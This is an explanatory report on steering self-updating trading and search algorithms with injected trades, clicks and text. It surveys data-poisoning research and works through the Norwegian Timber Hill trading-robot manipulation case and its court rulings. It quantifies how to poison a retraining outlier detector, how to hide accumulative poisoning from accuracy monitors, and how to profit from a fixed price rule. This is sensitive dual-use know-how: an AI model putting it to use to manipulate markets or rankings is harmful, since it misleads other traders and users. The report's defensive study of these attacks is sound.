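# Manipulating self-updating trading and search algorithms with injected data

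## What it means to steer an algorithm through its data

A dealer's computer quotes a price for a seldom-traded share and raises it a little each time somebody buys. A trader can push the quote up by buying a few small lots in a row, then sell the dealer a larger holding at the higher price. A search engine counts which results people click and moves the popular ones up the page. Someone who wants a page to rank higher can repeat the same search and click on that page every time.

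In both examples an outsider changes what a program does without touching its code, using only the ability to trade or search that every customer has. The programs open to this are self-updating algorithms, whose outputs change automatically as new data arrive, by a fixed rule or by learning. The update rule is the formula by which a new data point changes the algorithm's estimates, prices or rankings. An injected data point is a trade, order, click, query or text that somebody supplies to change what the algorithm does. People have injected data into working systems. For example, two day traders did so by trading with a robot of the firm Timber Hill in 2007–2008, and Google did so by testing its rival Bing with invented searches in 2010–2011.

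### Order books and results pages

Most electronic exchanges match buyers with sellers through an order book, the list of unfilled buy and sell orders at each price. A limit order has a set price and stays in the book until somebody trades against it or its owner cancels it. A market order has no set price and trades immediately against the best order on the other side. *Market Making via Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives an example in which the highest buy order (the best bid) is at 100.00 and the lowest sell order (the best ask) is at 100.50. The gap between them, 0.50, is the spread. The midpoint, 100.25, is the mid-price, which many models treat as "the price" of the share.

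Suppose the best bid is 100.00, only 200 shares are on offer at 100.50, and the next sell order is at 101.00. A market order for 200 shares raises the best ask to 101.00 and the mid-price from 100.25 to 100.50. That change in the mid-price is the order's price impact. A trader could instead raise the mid-price from 100.25 to 100.35 without buying anything, by placing a limit order to buy at 100.20, and may cancel the order a moment later. Cancelling is routine, and *A Deterministic Limit Order Book Simulator with Hawkes-Driven Order Flow* (2025) lists it with market and limit orders as a basic order type.

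Programs read the order book because it is informative. *Deep Learning for Limit Order Books* (2016) describes it as the known supply and demand at each price, from which a model can forecast where the best bid and ask will go next. Everyone in the market can see the standing bids and offers, but according to the *Futures Glossary* of the CFTC, the US futures regulator, an order book generally hides who placed them. So a program can see a bid for 5,000 shares at 100.20 but has no direct way to tell whether the bidder intends to buy.

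A market maker is a trader who continuously offers both to buy and to sell, earning the difference between the two prices but bearing the risk of holding what it has bought. The Saudi Capital Market Authority's *Market Maker* includes this risk in its definition. *Market Making*, an explainer by the trading firm Optiver, says that a market maker usually calculates a theoretical price for the instrument, then sets a margin based on the risk. With a theoretical price of 50.00 and a margin of 0.10 on each side, the firm bids 49.90 and asks 50.10. If the theoretical price depends on other people's trades, those people can influence both quotes by trading.

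A search engine answers a query with a ranked results page, a list of links with the highest-scoring ones at the top. The click-through rate of a result or advertisement is the share of its showings that end in a click, so 100 clicks in 1,000 showings is a rate of 10%. People tend to look at the top of the page first, so a high rank itself brings clicks. An engine that ranks by clicks has to correct for this, or it will reinforce its own earlier rankings. A tail query is a search that very few people make, so little click data exists for it.

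### Four kinds of program

The simplest self-updating algorithm is a fixed rule that moves a price after each trade. For example, the rule might raise the price by 0.05 after a customer buys and lower it by 0.05 after a customer sells, so ten purchases in a row raise it by 0.50. This program doesn't learn. Every purchase has the same effect, and a trader who has worked out the size of the step can calculate the whole path of prices in advance.

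A slightly more elaborate algorithm keeps a table of how often each result was shown and clicked for each query, and ranks results by the ratio of clicks to showings. If a result has 100 clicks in 1,000 showings, 20 false searches that each end in a click raise its click-through rate from 10% to 11.8% (120 in 1,020). If a result for a rare query has one click in ten showings, the same 20 clicks raise its rate from 10% to 70% (21 in 30). *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes the same weakness in a spam filter that scores words by how often they occur in spam. Common words have stable scores, but a few attack emails can change the score of a rare word because the filter has so little honest data on it.

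Other programs re-estimate the parameters of a model. A parameter here is a number that sets how much weight a given feature of a page or a market carries in the prediction. One common update rule for such a weight w is

new w = old w + η × (y − ŷ) × x

where x is the value of the feature, ŷ is what the model predicted, y is what happened and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Let the model predict a click with probability 0.2, let the click occur (y = 1), and let η be 0.1 and x be 1. The weight rises by 0.08. Had the model already predicted 0.9, the same click would have added only 0.01, so injected data push hardest where they contradict the model most. The altered weight also applies to pages that the attacker never clicked. False clicks on one site may lift every page that shares its features, which gives the attack a longer reach than it has against a table of counts and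 makes its effects harder to aim.

The last kind of system uses a fixed model to read new text. A trading program may score each headline as good or bad news for a company and buy or sell based on the score. Its developers trained the model once, and new headlines don't change it. This report still covers such programs because their orders depend on the text they receive, which an outsider may be able to supply.

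Real systems often combine these. The news reader's orders go into the order book, where a second program may learn from them.

### Why operators let the data in

A program whose outputs never changed could not be steered through its data, but it would be mostly useless. Share prices respond to events, so a market maker that kept yesterday's quote would lose money to traders who had seen today's news. A search engine also has to keep up, because users' tastes change and pages appear and disappear daily.

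Stationarity is the assumption that future data will come from the same distribution as past data. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) explain in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* that a learner that trains continuously can rely on a weaker version of this assumption because it adapts to long-term changes. They add that such a learner by definition changes its predictions over time, which gives an adversary the opportunity to influence how they change, and that gradual attacks may be hard to detect.

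A single point's influence depends on the algorithm's memory, meaning how much past data still counts in the current estimate. If the estimate is the plain average m of the last n points, and the program adds a new point x, the average moves by (x − m)/(n + 1). A point that lies 100 above the average moves it by 10 when nine points are in memory, and by 0.1 when 999 are. A long memory dilutes false data and true changes in the market equally, because the formula gives both the same weight.

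Barreno and colleagues describe this tradeoff for learners in general. The more a learner relies on prior knowledge rather than new data, the less an adversary can influence it, but the less it can adapt to honest data. An operator can choose a balance between adaptation and protection, and can look for other evidence about which data are genuine, but cannot fully achieve both through the memory setting alone.

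### Poisoning and evasion

Barreno and colleagues sorted attacks on learning systems along three axes. Their running example was an intrusion detector, a program that classifies network traffic as normal or hostile, so some of their terms need to be adapted for markets and search.

Of the taxonomy's three axes, influence matters most here. Causative attacks alter the training process by influencing the training data. Exploratory attacks leave training unchanged and discover information through other techniques, such as probing the learner or analysing it offline. The second axis, specificity, runs from targeted attacks, which concern one point or a small set of points, to indiscriminate ones, where almost any error serves the attacker. For example, an attack could range from raising one page for one query to spoiling a rival's rankings in general. The third axis is the kind of harm, where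 an integrity attack gets hostile traffic accepted as normal and an availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes unusable. A trader who wants one wrong price at one moment is closer to the integrity end, since the scheme pays only while the algorithm keeps trading.

Later writers mostly speak of poisoning and evasion. Poisoning means supplying data that change what a model learns, and so its later behaviour. It corresponds closely to the causative attack. Evasion means supplying an input that makes a fixed model err on that input, without changing the model. It covers part of the exploratory class, which also includes probing for its own sake. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a terminology that the US standards institute NIST published, tie the two words to stages: poisoning happens while a model trains, evasion after its deployment.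 (The sources disagree about who came first. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, credit Barreno and colleagues with introducing poisoning attacks, while Vassilev and colleagues point to work of the same year on programs that generate signatures of computer worms.)

The division between training and deployment is awkward for a program that never stops training. A click on a results page is both a response to the deployed ranking and a training example for the next one. A more practical test is what lasting change the injected data point makes to the program.

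| Program | What an injected point changes | How long the change lasts | Usual term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price rule | The current quote | Until other trades move the quote back or the operator resets it | Neither fits well |
| Table of click counts | The rate for one query and result | As long as the count stays in memory | Poisoning |
| Model that re-estimates parameters | Weights that apply to many inputs | Until later training outweighs or drops the point | Poisoning |
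| Fixed model that reads text | The decision on that text | The model itself does not change | Evasion |

Two of these entries need a caveat. A trade that moves the price set by a fixed rule affects later quotes, as poisoning would, but it corrupts no learning because the rule is a formula working as its designers wrote it. A false headline only loosely fits evasion, by which researchers usually mean a small alteration that makes a model misclassify its input. A trading program may classify a false headline correctly and still lose money because the news is untrue, so improving the model's accuracy at interpreting text wouldn't help.

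### One extreme point or many ordinary ones

An outlier attack uses one or a few extreme data points, while a coordinated attack uses many points that each look ordinary but all push the algorithm in the same direction.

A plain average shows the difference. Suppose an algorithm has 99 values in memory, all equal to 10, and an attacker wants the average to reach 11. The attacker can inject either one value of 110 or 99 values of 12. The single value takes little effort to inject, but a simple limit on how far any point may lie from the rest would catch it. The 99 values could each pass such a limit, but the attacker has to supply as many points as all the honest participants together. If the algorithm used the median (the middle value) instead of the average, the value of 110 would leave the estimate at 10, but the 99 values of 12 would still bring it to 11.

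Many learning methods assume that data points are independent draws from one distribution. Huang and colleagues note that an adversary who creates correlation between points breaks that assumption, which is partly how coordination does damage. They also warn that an attacker can use repeated retraining to amplify a small effect over many rounds. Each shift then becomes part of the baseline the algorithm uses to evaluate the next batch.

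### What the attacker knows and controls

Huang and colleagues divide the attacker's knowledge into three parts: the learning algorithm, the features it uses and the data it trains on. They advise designers to assume that the algorithm is public, following the cryptographic rule that security should not rely on unrealistic expectations of secrecy. The training data are easier to protect, and assuming that the attacker knows everything may be too pessimistic. In NIST's terminology, a white-box attacker knows the whole system, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond its answers, and a gray-box attacker falls in between.

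When data arrives as a stream, time also limits the attacker. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (2018) separates a semi-online from a fully-online setting, and *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) describes what the attacker can do in each. The semi-online attacker knows the entire stream, including future data, can insert points anywhere in it, and cares only about the final model. The fully-online attacker knows only the stream so far, can insert points only at set positions, and tries to increase the model's errors throughout the stream. A live market is closer to the fully-online case, because nobody knows tomorrow's orders. Even in that case, both papers assume the attacker knows the model, which a real trader often has to infer.

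An attacker can control the data in two main ways. Under what Huang and colleagues call the insertion model, the attacker can add a limited number of points with any content. Under the alteration model, the attacker can change any or all of the existing points, each by a limited amount. Which model fits largely depends on what the algorithm counts as a point. If each order or click is a point, insertion probably fits, because an outsider normally cannot edit another person's order or click. If the algorithm reads total trading volume per minute, the alteration model fits better, because every added order changes a figure to which other people's orders also contribute.

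An attacker's control also depends on who supplies the labels. In the spam filter that Huang and colleagues studied, the attacker could write any email but had to rely on the victim to mark it as spam. When a search engine treats a click as evidence that a result is good, the person who clicks supplies both the example and the label.

An attacker who can only observe outputs may still learn a lot about an algorithm. Barreno and colleagues point out that feedback as slight as "Request denied" lets an adversary map which inputs a system accepts. A few well-chosen probes could be enough for an attacker who knows the algorithm, but one who has no idea what type of rule it uses could need a number of probes proportional to the size of the input space. Probing is easy in a public order book because anyone can make a small trade and watch where the quotes go next, and the book's anonymity hides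 who is testing. Each test trade puts some money at risk, whereas a test search is usually free.

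## An outlier detector that retrains on what it accepts

An outlier detector separates ordinary data points from unusual ones. Barreno and colleagues analysed one of the simplest detectors that also learns. It accepts a new point only if the point lies within a fixed distance R of a centre, which is the average of the points accepted so far. After accepting a point, it recomputes the centre to include it. They offered the detector as an illustration simple enough to analyse exactly, and didn't claim that it was state of the art.

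A trading program could clean its price data with the same rule. Suppose it estimates a share's value as the average of past trade prices, currently 50.00, and ignores any trade more than 0.50 away from that average (R = 0.50). An outlier attack with one false trade at 60.00 fails because the filter drops it. But a trade at 50.49 passes the filter and slightly raises both the average and the highest price the filter will accept next time. In a coordinated poisoning attack, the attacker can repeat such trades until the average reaches a price that the filter would have rejected at the start.

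The basic analysis assumes a powerful attacker who knows the rule, R and the current centre, can inject a point anywhere and supplies all the new data. It also assumes that R never changes and that the detector recomputes the centre after every point. The attacker then does best by always placing the next point just inside the boundary, on the side facing the target. This reduces the problem to movement along a line, however many features the data have. If the target lies at distance L from the original centre, the attacker has to move the centre by L − R before the detector accepts the target.

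### If all history counts equally

Let the detector hold n points with average c. The attacker adds a point at c + R, and the average moves up by R/(n + 1). The next point, placed R above the new centre, moves it by R/(n + 2), and so on. After M attack points

shift = R × [1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + M)] ≈ R × ln((n + M)/n)

To shift the average by D times R, the attacker needs M ≈ n(e^D − 1) points. With n = 1,000 and D = 3, that is about 19,100 points, which would move the average in the price example from 50.00 to 51.50.

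Barreno and colleagues give n(e^D − 1) as a lower bound on the attacker's effort. Kloft and Laskov (2010) prove the same bound in a different way in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*. The effort grows exponentially because the attacker's earlier points stay in the average and slow its movement. Each further shift of R multiplies the number of points in memory by about 2.7.

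The old honest points provide nearly all of this protection. If the detector starts with a centre but no stored points, the first attack point becomes the new average and moves the centre by R, the second moves it by R/2, and the eleventh takes the total past 3R. With 1,000 stored honest points, an attacker needs 19,100 points to move the centre that far. A detector for a newly listed share or a rarely searched query would start with almost no stored points.

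If the detector recomputes the centre only after collecting a batch, every point in the batch must lie within R of the old centre, and one retraining always moves the centre by less than R. Barreno and colleagues show that an attacker with a limited number of retrainings should make each batch larger than the last. By their reasoning, when n = 1,000, a shift of 3R is impossible in three retrainings, takes about 255,000 points in four, and takes about 34,400 in ten. The attacker therefore needs more points when the detector retrains less often, but the estimate also responds later to real changes.

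An attacker who places every point on the boundary leaves a suspicious pile of data at the edge of what the filter accepts. Points placed R/2 from the centre would look more ordinary, but each one moves the centre half as far, so a shift of 3R takes n(e^6 − 1), or about 402,000, points. If the operator halves R, a boundary attack needs that same number of points to move the centre the same distance, but the filter also rejects more honest data.

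### If old data fade

Since a long memory also dilutes true changes, Kloft and Laskov studied detectors with a fixed memory. Their simplest version gives each new point x the same weight forever:

new centre = old centre + (x − old centre)/n

A point placed R away now moves the centre by R/n, however many points the attacker has already added. M points therefore shift it by MR/n, so a shift of 3R takes 3,000 points when n = 1,000.

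| Desired shift (n = 1,000) | Points needed, all history kept | Points needed, fixed weight 1/n |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1R | 105 | 100 |
| 1R | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 3R | 19,100 | 3,000 |
| 5R | 147,400 | 5,000 |

For small shifts, the two rules are almost equally weak. The long memory is much safer only when the attacker wants to go far beyond what the detector currently accepts. Placing points at R/2 also hinders the attacker less under the short memory, where it only doubles the number of points needed, to 6,000 for a shift of 3R.

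Kloft and Laskov considered several other ways for a program to limit its memory. Dropping a random old point for each new one gives the same result on average. They treat dropping the oldest point as essentially equivalent, but the centre can then drift about twice as fast. Once attack points fill the window, each lies one step ahead of the last, and the newest is about n/2 steps ahead of the average. The filter allows the newest point to be up to R ahead, so each step can be about 2R/n. Starting from 1,000 honest points, the shift of 3R takes roughly 1,700 attack points.

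Another rule drops the stored point nearest to the new one, to keep the stored data diverse. Kloft and Laskov simulated this rule with 100 stored points and 500 attack points, in spaces of 2 to 100 dimensions. The centre still moved in proportion to the number of attack points. It moved faster in higher dimensions, where this rule did worse than the simple fixed weight.

### If honest data keep arriving

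So far the attacker has supplied every new point, which is unrealistic for any busy market or website. Let a share v of new points come from the attacker and the rest from honest users, whose points average out at the original centre. If the centre has already moved by a distance s, an attack point pushes it a further R/n and an average honest point pulls it back by s/n. The expected movement per arrival is

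[vR − (1 − v)s]/n

which is zero at s = vR/(1 − v). At an attack share of 10%, the shift settles at about 0.11R. In the price example the average would stop near 50.06, however long the attack went on. Kloft and Laskov prove this limit for the fixed-weight rule and call it a much stronger guarantee than the exponential cost of the all-history rule.

The memory n doesn't affect the limit, only how fast the centre moves. With n = 1,000 and v = 10%, the centre covers half the distance to its limit in about 770 arrivals, 77 of them the attacker's. When the attack stops, honest data halve the remaining shift about every 690 arrivals. A longer memory slows both the damage and the recovery, so it helps against a short attack but not a sustained one.

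This result assumes that the detector accepts every honest point, even after the centre has moved. But as the centre moves, the detector starts to reject honest points on the far side, which then no longer pull the centre back. This happens sooner if the honest data are more widely spread. If they all sit close to the original centre, the detector keeps accepting them until the shift reaches R, which takes an attack share of one half. Above that share, the detector ends up rejecting all the honest data and learning only from the attacker, so the centre keeps moving away.

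The detector fails at a much lower attack share when the honest data are widely spread. If honest points are spread evenly between R below and R above the original centre, then after a shift of s the detector accepts a fraction 1 − s/(2R) of them. Each accepted point pulls the centre back by only s/2 on average, because the detector rejects the farthest points, which would have pulled hardest. The total pull is greatest at s = R, where it can just balance an attack share of 20%.

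| Attack share | Settled shift, honest data close to the centre | Settled shift, honest data spread evenly out to R |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05R | 0.11R |
| 10% | 0.11R | 0.25R |
| 15% | 0.18R | 0.46R |
| 25% | 0.33R | Runs away |
| 50% | 1.00R | Runs away |

Rejections of honest points can also alert the operator to an attack. In the evenly spread case at a 10% attack share, the detector eventually rejects 13% of honest points, up from none before the attack. Kloft and Laskov analysed a detector that restores a safe earlier state and suspends learning when the false alarm rate passes a cap α. They show that this keeps the expected shift below R × [v + α(1 − v)]/[(1 − v)(1 − α)]. With v = 10% and a cap of 0.5%, the bound is 0.117R, close to the simple limit. The operator needs a reliable estimate of the false alarm rate, and Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data back, for example for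 24 hours, before the detector learns from it.

Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on requests to a real web server, with 2,950 honest requests and 69 hostile ones of 20 types. The detector rejected about 0.1% of honest requests, and the hostile types lay only 0.06R to 0.18R outside its boundary. They calculated that an attacker would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of traffic to get a hostile request accepted, depending on its type (their text rounds this to 5–20%). For one hostile request with a calculated threshold of 15.2%, a simulated attack failed at a 14% share and succeeded at 16%. The formula was accurate for this traffic, but the evenly spread example shows that it may not be for other data. Limiting the detector's movement to 0.11R would still have let in several of the 20 types.

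### Planning the attack over time

In the models above, the greedy strategy of pushing as hard as possible at each step is also the best in the long run. This stops being true if larger changes carry larger penalties. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, treated the attack as a problem in optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system over time while keeping the total penalty as low as possible. Their attacker can alter each data point before it reaches the learner. Each step adds a penalty for the size of the alteration and another for the learner's remaining distance from the attacker's target. The attacker knows the update rule and the data so far but must estimate future data.

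In one demonstration, the learner tracked the centres of two clusters of numbers, whose true values were −1 and +1. Its estimates started at −2 and +2, and the attacker wanted to drive them outwards to −3 and +3 while the honest data pulled them inwards. Over 500 points, the attacker's total loss (lower is better for the attacker) was 3,643 with no attack, and a greedy attack reduced it only slightly, to 3,372. An attacker who planned 100 steps ahead and replanned after each step reduced it to 1,265. Perfect knowledge of the future would have reduced it only to 1,256.

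The planned attack incurred high penalties early by making large alterations, then held the learner near the target with small ones. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in ten experiments on real data sets. They also trained an attack policy by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the penalties its own actions incur. This policy did almost as well in the demonstration, at 1,267, and training it doesn't require a formula for the learner's update rule. The result suggests that an attacker needs a fair idea of what typical data look like but doesn't need to foresee the data stream. But the attacker in these tests could alter every data point, which an ordinary trader or search user can't do.

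Timing matters even to an attacker who can alter only a few points. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* compared learners whose learning rate stayed constant, fell slowly or fell fast, on streams of 400 examples. Learners whose rate fell fast were the most vulnerable, and the best attacks on them concentrated on the start of the stream. For the other two, the best attacks came near the end when only the final model mattered. This is consistent with how the detector's centre moves. If the centre is an average over all history, it is very easy to move before honest data have accumulated and hard to move later.

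### Damage that appears suddenly

The centre moves smoothly, but the decisions that depend on it may not. Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, studied an attacker who alters only the labels. They used a "teacher-student" model, in which one function (the teacher) produces the true labels and a learner of the same form (the student) is trained on them. The attacker moves each label a fraction a of the way from the true value to a false target. With large batches of data, the student eventually settles the same fraction a of the way to the target. If C is the cost of altering labels relative to the benefit of a misled student, the attacker chooses a to minimise

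C × a² + (1 − a)²

and the answer is a = 1/(1 + C). Cheaper alterations therefore move the student further, without any jump.

If the target is the exact opposite of the truth, an item with a true score of +1 has a target score of −1, and the student's score is (1 − 2a) times the true score. At a = 0.4, every score is a fifth of its true size but still has the right sign, so a classifier that uses the sign makes no mistakes. At a = 0.6, every sign is wrong. Accuracy drops from 100% to zero at a = 0.5, which corresponds to C = 1. The orders of a trading program that bought on positive scores and sold on negative ones could look normal until the attack was nearly strong enough to reverse them all.

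With small batches the drop is more gradual, but the attack is more effective because the attacker can fit each alteration to the particular data. At C = 1, the student moves halfway to the target with very large batches and three-quarters of the way with single examples. If the attacker can alter only 10% of each large batch, the student moves only 9% of the way at the same C. Margiotta and colleagues also trained four kinds of image classifier on real pictures of handwritten digits or of cats and dogs, and accuracy collapsed past a critical attack strength in all of them. Neither the student nor the classifiers had a defence.

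Margiotta and colleagues disagree with Zhang and colleagues about greedy attacks, finding them nearly as good as attacks with full knowledge of the future. The two teams probably meant different things by "greedy". Margiotta and colleagues let the attacker give extra weight to the next step's effect on the learner, and calibrated that weight in advance. A single update changes a slow learner very little, so an attacker who counts only the immediate benefit has little reason to make a large alteration.

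An attacker can also hide the damage on purpose. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, designed an attack for systems whose operators watch accuracy and stop training when it falls. The attacker first makes many small alterations to the data that keep accuracy roughly constant but bring the model into a state where learning from a particular later batch will harm it, even if that batch contains only unaltered data.

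Their most dramatic result came from an image classifier already trained for 20,000 steps on clean data. After 1,000 steps of hidden preparation, its accuracy was still 82.09%, but a single update on a clean trigger batch cut it to 27.66%. Without the preparation, a poisoned batch only lowered accuracy from 83.38% to 72.07%. However, these figures come from a simulation of federated learning, in which many devices compute changes to a shared model and send them to a server. The attacker altered those changes directly, which gives far more control than supplying data does.

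Pang and colleagues also simulated ordinary online learning with an attacker who could only slightly alter the training images, which is closer to the position of someone who injects trades or clicks. The trigger batch lowered accuracy by at most about 12 percentage points. When the attacker could alter only a tenth of each batch, the drop was 2 to 6 points.

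## Two day traders and the Timber Hill trading robot, 2007–2008

The detectors and classifiers described so far all learn, so false data can corrupt their estimates. The trading robot of Timber Hill, a market maker owned by the US firm Interactive Brokers, used a fixed rule, rather than a learned one, to move its prices after every trade. Two Norwegian day traders worked out the rule and made money by trading against it.

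The case went through three courts, and the fullest account is the final judgment, *HR-2012-00919-A*, which Norway's Supreme Court (Norges Høyesterett) delivered on 2 May 2012. The judges call the traders only A and B, but the press named them as Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, for example in Finextra's *Norwegian day traders accused of breaking Timber Hill algo and manipulating prices*. Both men tried to profit from price changes within the day and held no shares overnight. They didn't know each other and discovered the weakness separately, but they exploited it in the same way, through an internet broker.

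### The robot's rule

In the shares concerned, the robot usually kept a buy order and a higher sell order in the order book all day. It raised both quotes after somebody bought from it and lowered both after somebody sold to it. This was reasonable, because a buyer may have reason to think the share is worth more. The weakness was that the size of the trade made no difference. Buying 10 of the 1,000 shares on offer moved the quotes as far as buying all 1,000. After a small purchase, the robot cancelled the rest of its sell order and entered new orders at higher prices.

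Larsen and Veiby inferred this from the orders and trades they could see, and assumed that a pre-programmed computer was responsible. According to Information Age, Larsen told a Norwegian newspaper that the system was "fairly obvious" and that a few trades against it were enough to see how it behaved.

The scheme was a coordinated attack but not poisoning, because nothing the traders did changed the robot's rule. The robot responded to the last small purchase just as it had to the first, even after repeated losses.

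### Buying the price up

Norway's Supreme Court divided the scheme into three phases. The trader first bought a relatively large number of shares at the robot's undisturbed selling price. The trader then made a series of small purchases, each at the robot's newly raised price and for fewer shares than the robot was offering. Once the robot's buying price had risen far enough, the trader sold all the shares back to it.

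In an invented example of where the profit comes from, the robot bids 99.5 and asks 100.5, and every trade moves both quotes by 0.5.

| Trade | Shares | Price | Bid and ask afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large purchase | 1,000 | 100.5 | 100.0 / 101.0 |
| Small purchase | 10 | 101.0 | 100.5 / 101.5 |
| Small purchase | 10 | 101.5 | 101.0 / 102.0 |
| Small purchase | 10 | 102.0 | 101.5 / 102.5 |
| Small purchase | 10 | 102.5 | 102.0 / 103.0 |
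| Small purchase | 10 | 103.0 | 102.5 / 103.5 |
| Sale | 1,050 | 102.5 | 102.0 / 103.0 |

The purchases cost 105,600 and the sale brings in 107,625, a profit of 2,025. Nearly all of it comes from the first 1,000 shares, which the trader buys at 100.5 and sells at 102.5. The trader buys the other 50 shares to move the price, and they make only 25.

Without the small purchases, the trader would sell the 1,000 shares back at 100.0 and lose 500 to the spread. With one small purchase the trader loses 5, and with two the trader makes 495. Each further small purchase adds slightly more than 500 to the profit and requires an outlay of only about 1,000, almost all of which the trader gets back.

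The sale is the weak point of the plan, because the robot also lowers its quotes when somebody sells to it. The example assumes that the robot buys all 1,050 shares at one price. In practice, the traders sold as many shares as the robot was bidding for, then sold any left over at its next, lower bid. If the trader in the example sells in four equal parts, at 102.5, 102.0, 101.5 and 101.0, the profit falls to about 1,240. With nine parts, the trader loses 75. So to make a profit, the trader has to push the price up with many small trades and then sell in a few large ones.

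The traders sometimes did the reverse, selling a large block first, pushing the price down with several small sales, and then buying the shares back cheaply. With the same invented numbers, the robot's ask ends at 97.5 and the profit is again 2,025.

### Why the shares had to be quiet

The traders used the scheme on Hafslund's B shares, Odfjell's B shares, and shares in Wilh. Wilhelmsen, all of which traded relatively rarely on the Oslo exchange. The Supreme Court considered the infrequent trading central to the scheme, along with the robot's programming, because there were few other buyers and sellers to disturb the price.

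If somebody else sells a few shares to the robot just before the trader's own sale in the example, the robot lowers its bid from 102.5 to 102.0, and the trader makes 525 less than expected. Even a tiny sale has this effect, because the robot changes its price by the same amount whatever the size of the trade. The traders therefore had to be quick, and they usually completed the whole chain of trades within a few minutes.

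Such activity is easy to notice, however, in a thinly traded share. Kjøde (2010), in *Robotsaken* ("The Robot Case"), a presentation at a seminar of Norway's financial regulator, reported that the same three member firms of the exchange took part in all the suspicious cases and accounted for 80% to 90% of the trading volume in most of them. The exchange's surveillance system raised automatic alarms several times from December 2007. On 14 March 2008 the price of Odfjell's B shares swung so much that the head of surveillance halted trading in them. Larsen later told the *Financial Times*, in a report AmCham reprinted as *Norwegian Day Traders Cleared of Wrongdoing*, that his problems began when he was "bored in Florida" and placed some larger trades.

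The prosecutors charged B with 42 instances of manipulation between 21 November 2007 and 31 March 2008, and A with 30 instances between 9 January and 14 March 2008. Before brokerage fees, B gained NOK 243,000, an average of about NOK 5,800 per instance, and A gained NOK 156,442, an average of about NOK 5,200. The approximate gains in Finextra's report suggest that B was Veiby and A was Larsen. Most instances made money, but some lost money.

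### A rule that takes size into account

The scheme would fail if the robot's price impact were proportional to the size of the trade. If a purchase of 1,000 shares still raised both quotes by 0.5, a purchase of 10 would raise them by only 0.005. The large purchase would take the bid to 100.0 as before, but the five small ones would add only 0.025 in total, and selling all 1,050 shares at 100.025 would lose about 524.

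The trader could respond by making the later purchases large too. Six purchases of 1,000 shares cost 610,500 in total and raise the bid to 102.5. If the robot buys at most 1,000 shares at each price, the trader must sell the 6,000 shares back in six sales, at bids that fall from 102.5 to 100.0, for a total of 607,500. The trader loses 3,000 because each share sells for 0.5 less than it cost. The last lot, for example, was bought at 103.0 and sells at 102.5.

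The limit on each sale is essential here. A robot that moved its price in proportion to size but agreed to buy all 6,000 shares at 102.5 would lose 4,500 to the same trader. To be safe, the rule has to apply within a large trade as well as after it, so that someone who sells a lot at once also gets a worse price. (The section on what manipulation costs and earns takes up the general conditions under which buying and selling back can make a profit.)

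Timber Hill eventually stopped the robot from adjusting its price after every trade, regardless of the trade's size. The robot's operators had to make this change because it couldn't do so itself.

### Conviction and acquittal

The Oslo district court convicted both men of market manipulation on 12 October 2010. It gave B a suspended prison sentence of 120 days and ordered him to give up NOK 165,000. It gave A a suspended sentence of 90 days and ordered him to give up NOK 105,000. According to the extracts that Kjøde quoted, the court found that the only purpose of the small trades in the middle was to provoke a reaction from the robot. It stressed that the men were charged with misleading the market through their trades with Timber Hill, not with misleading Timber Hill itself. The court also worried that such trading would spread if the law allowed it, and that the resulting price swings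 could put investors off the shares.

The Borgarting Court of Appeal acquitted them on 18 October 2011. By then the two sides agreed on the facts and disputed only the law. Norwegian law at the time, which implemented the EU's Market Abuse Directive of 2003, defined two relevant kinds of manipulation. One was trading that gave, or was likely to give, "false, incorrect or misleading signals" about supply, demand or price. The other was trading that "secures" a price at an abnormal or artificial level. The court interpreted "secures" as requiring the artificial price to last for some time.

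Norway's Supreme Court rejected that reading, relying on a July 2011 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. That case concerned a trader who pushed a share down to 73 euros for one second and bought 4,350 shares during it. The price soon settled at 80.15 euros, for a gain of almost 10%. The EU court ruled that an artificial price need not last for any minimum time, because such a requirement would undermine the purpose of the ban.

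All five Supreme Court judges agreed that Larsen and Veiby's trading met both definitions. The ban covered their trades even though the trades were real and put their own money at risk. The judges had no objection to trading for short-term profit rather than ownership, as much ordinary share trading does, but they distinguished between profiting from a price movement and creating one. In the middle phase, the traders bought shares only to make the robot raise its price, and the resulting price didn't come from normal supply and demand.

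Even so, the court upheld the acquittal by three votes to two. The majority relied on an unwritten exception in Norwegian criminal law for conduct that fits the words of a statute but that the legislature didn't mean to punish. Judge Webster, who wrote for the majority, explained why the ban on manipulation needed this exception by giving examples of conduct that isn't a crime. An investor who wants many shares might place a series of small orders to hide the true demand, which strictly speaking misleads the market. A well-known investor might buy a share expecting others to follow, and then sell to them.

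### Is it manipulation to exploit a robot's rule?

Webster acknowledged that there were strong arguments against the traders. They clearly intended to move the price, and she could see no worthy purpose in doing so. Their scheme also exactly matched one of the signs of manipulation listed in regulations under the act, a short burst of trading with a price change that later reverses.

On the other side, she gave weight to the two court-appointed experts and several other people in the market, who thought that participants generally accepted this way of trading. The traders had given no false information and had acted openly. The price rose because of how Timber Hill had programmed its robot. By exploiting the weakness, the traders had also helped remove a market inefficiency, since the robot stopped its irrational price adjustments. They had little potential to harm the market because they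 were small and the price returned to normal once they had finished. She reached her conclusion with doubt ("under tvil").

One of Webster's arguments applies well beyond this case. Large firms write trading programs to save money, and a firm may reasonably accept some losses to people who work out its program's pattern, because a better program would cost more than those losses. Webster was uneasy about using criminal law to stop other investors from adapting to a pattern that a firm had chosen to program. If the law did that, the firm would keep the savings from a simple rule while the threat of prosecution protected it from the rule's faults.

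Judge Tønder, with whom Judge Tjomsland agreed, would have convicted. Earlier preparatory documents had discussed lawful cases in which people influenced a price while pursuing some other aim, such as stabilising a share after a company had issued new ones. Larsen and Veiby created an artificial price solely to profit from it, which Tønder did not consider a legitimate reason. He also didn't accept that they had done the market a service by exposing the weakness, because they kept exploiting it until somebody exposed them, when they could have told the regulator.

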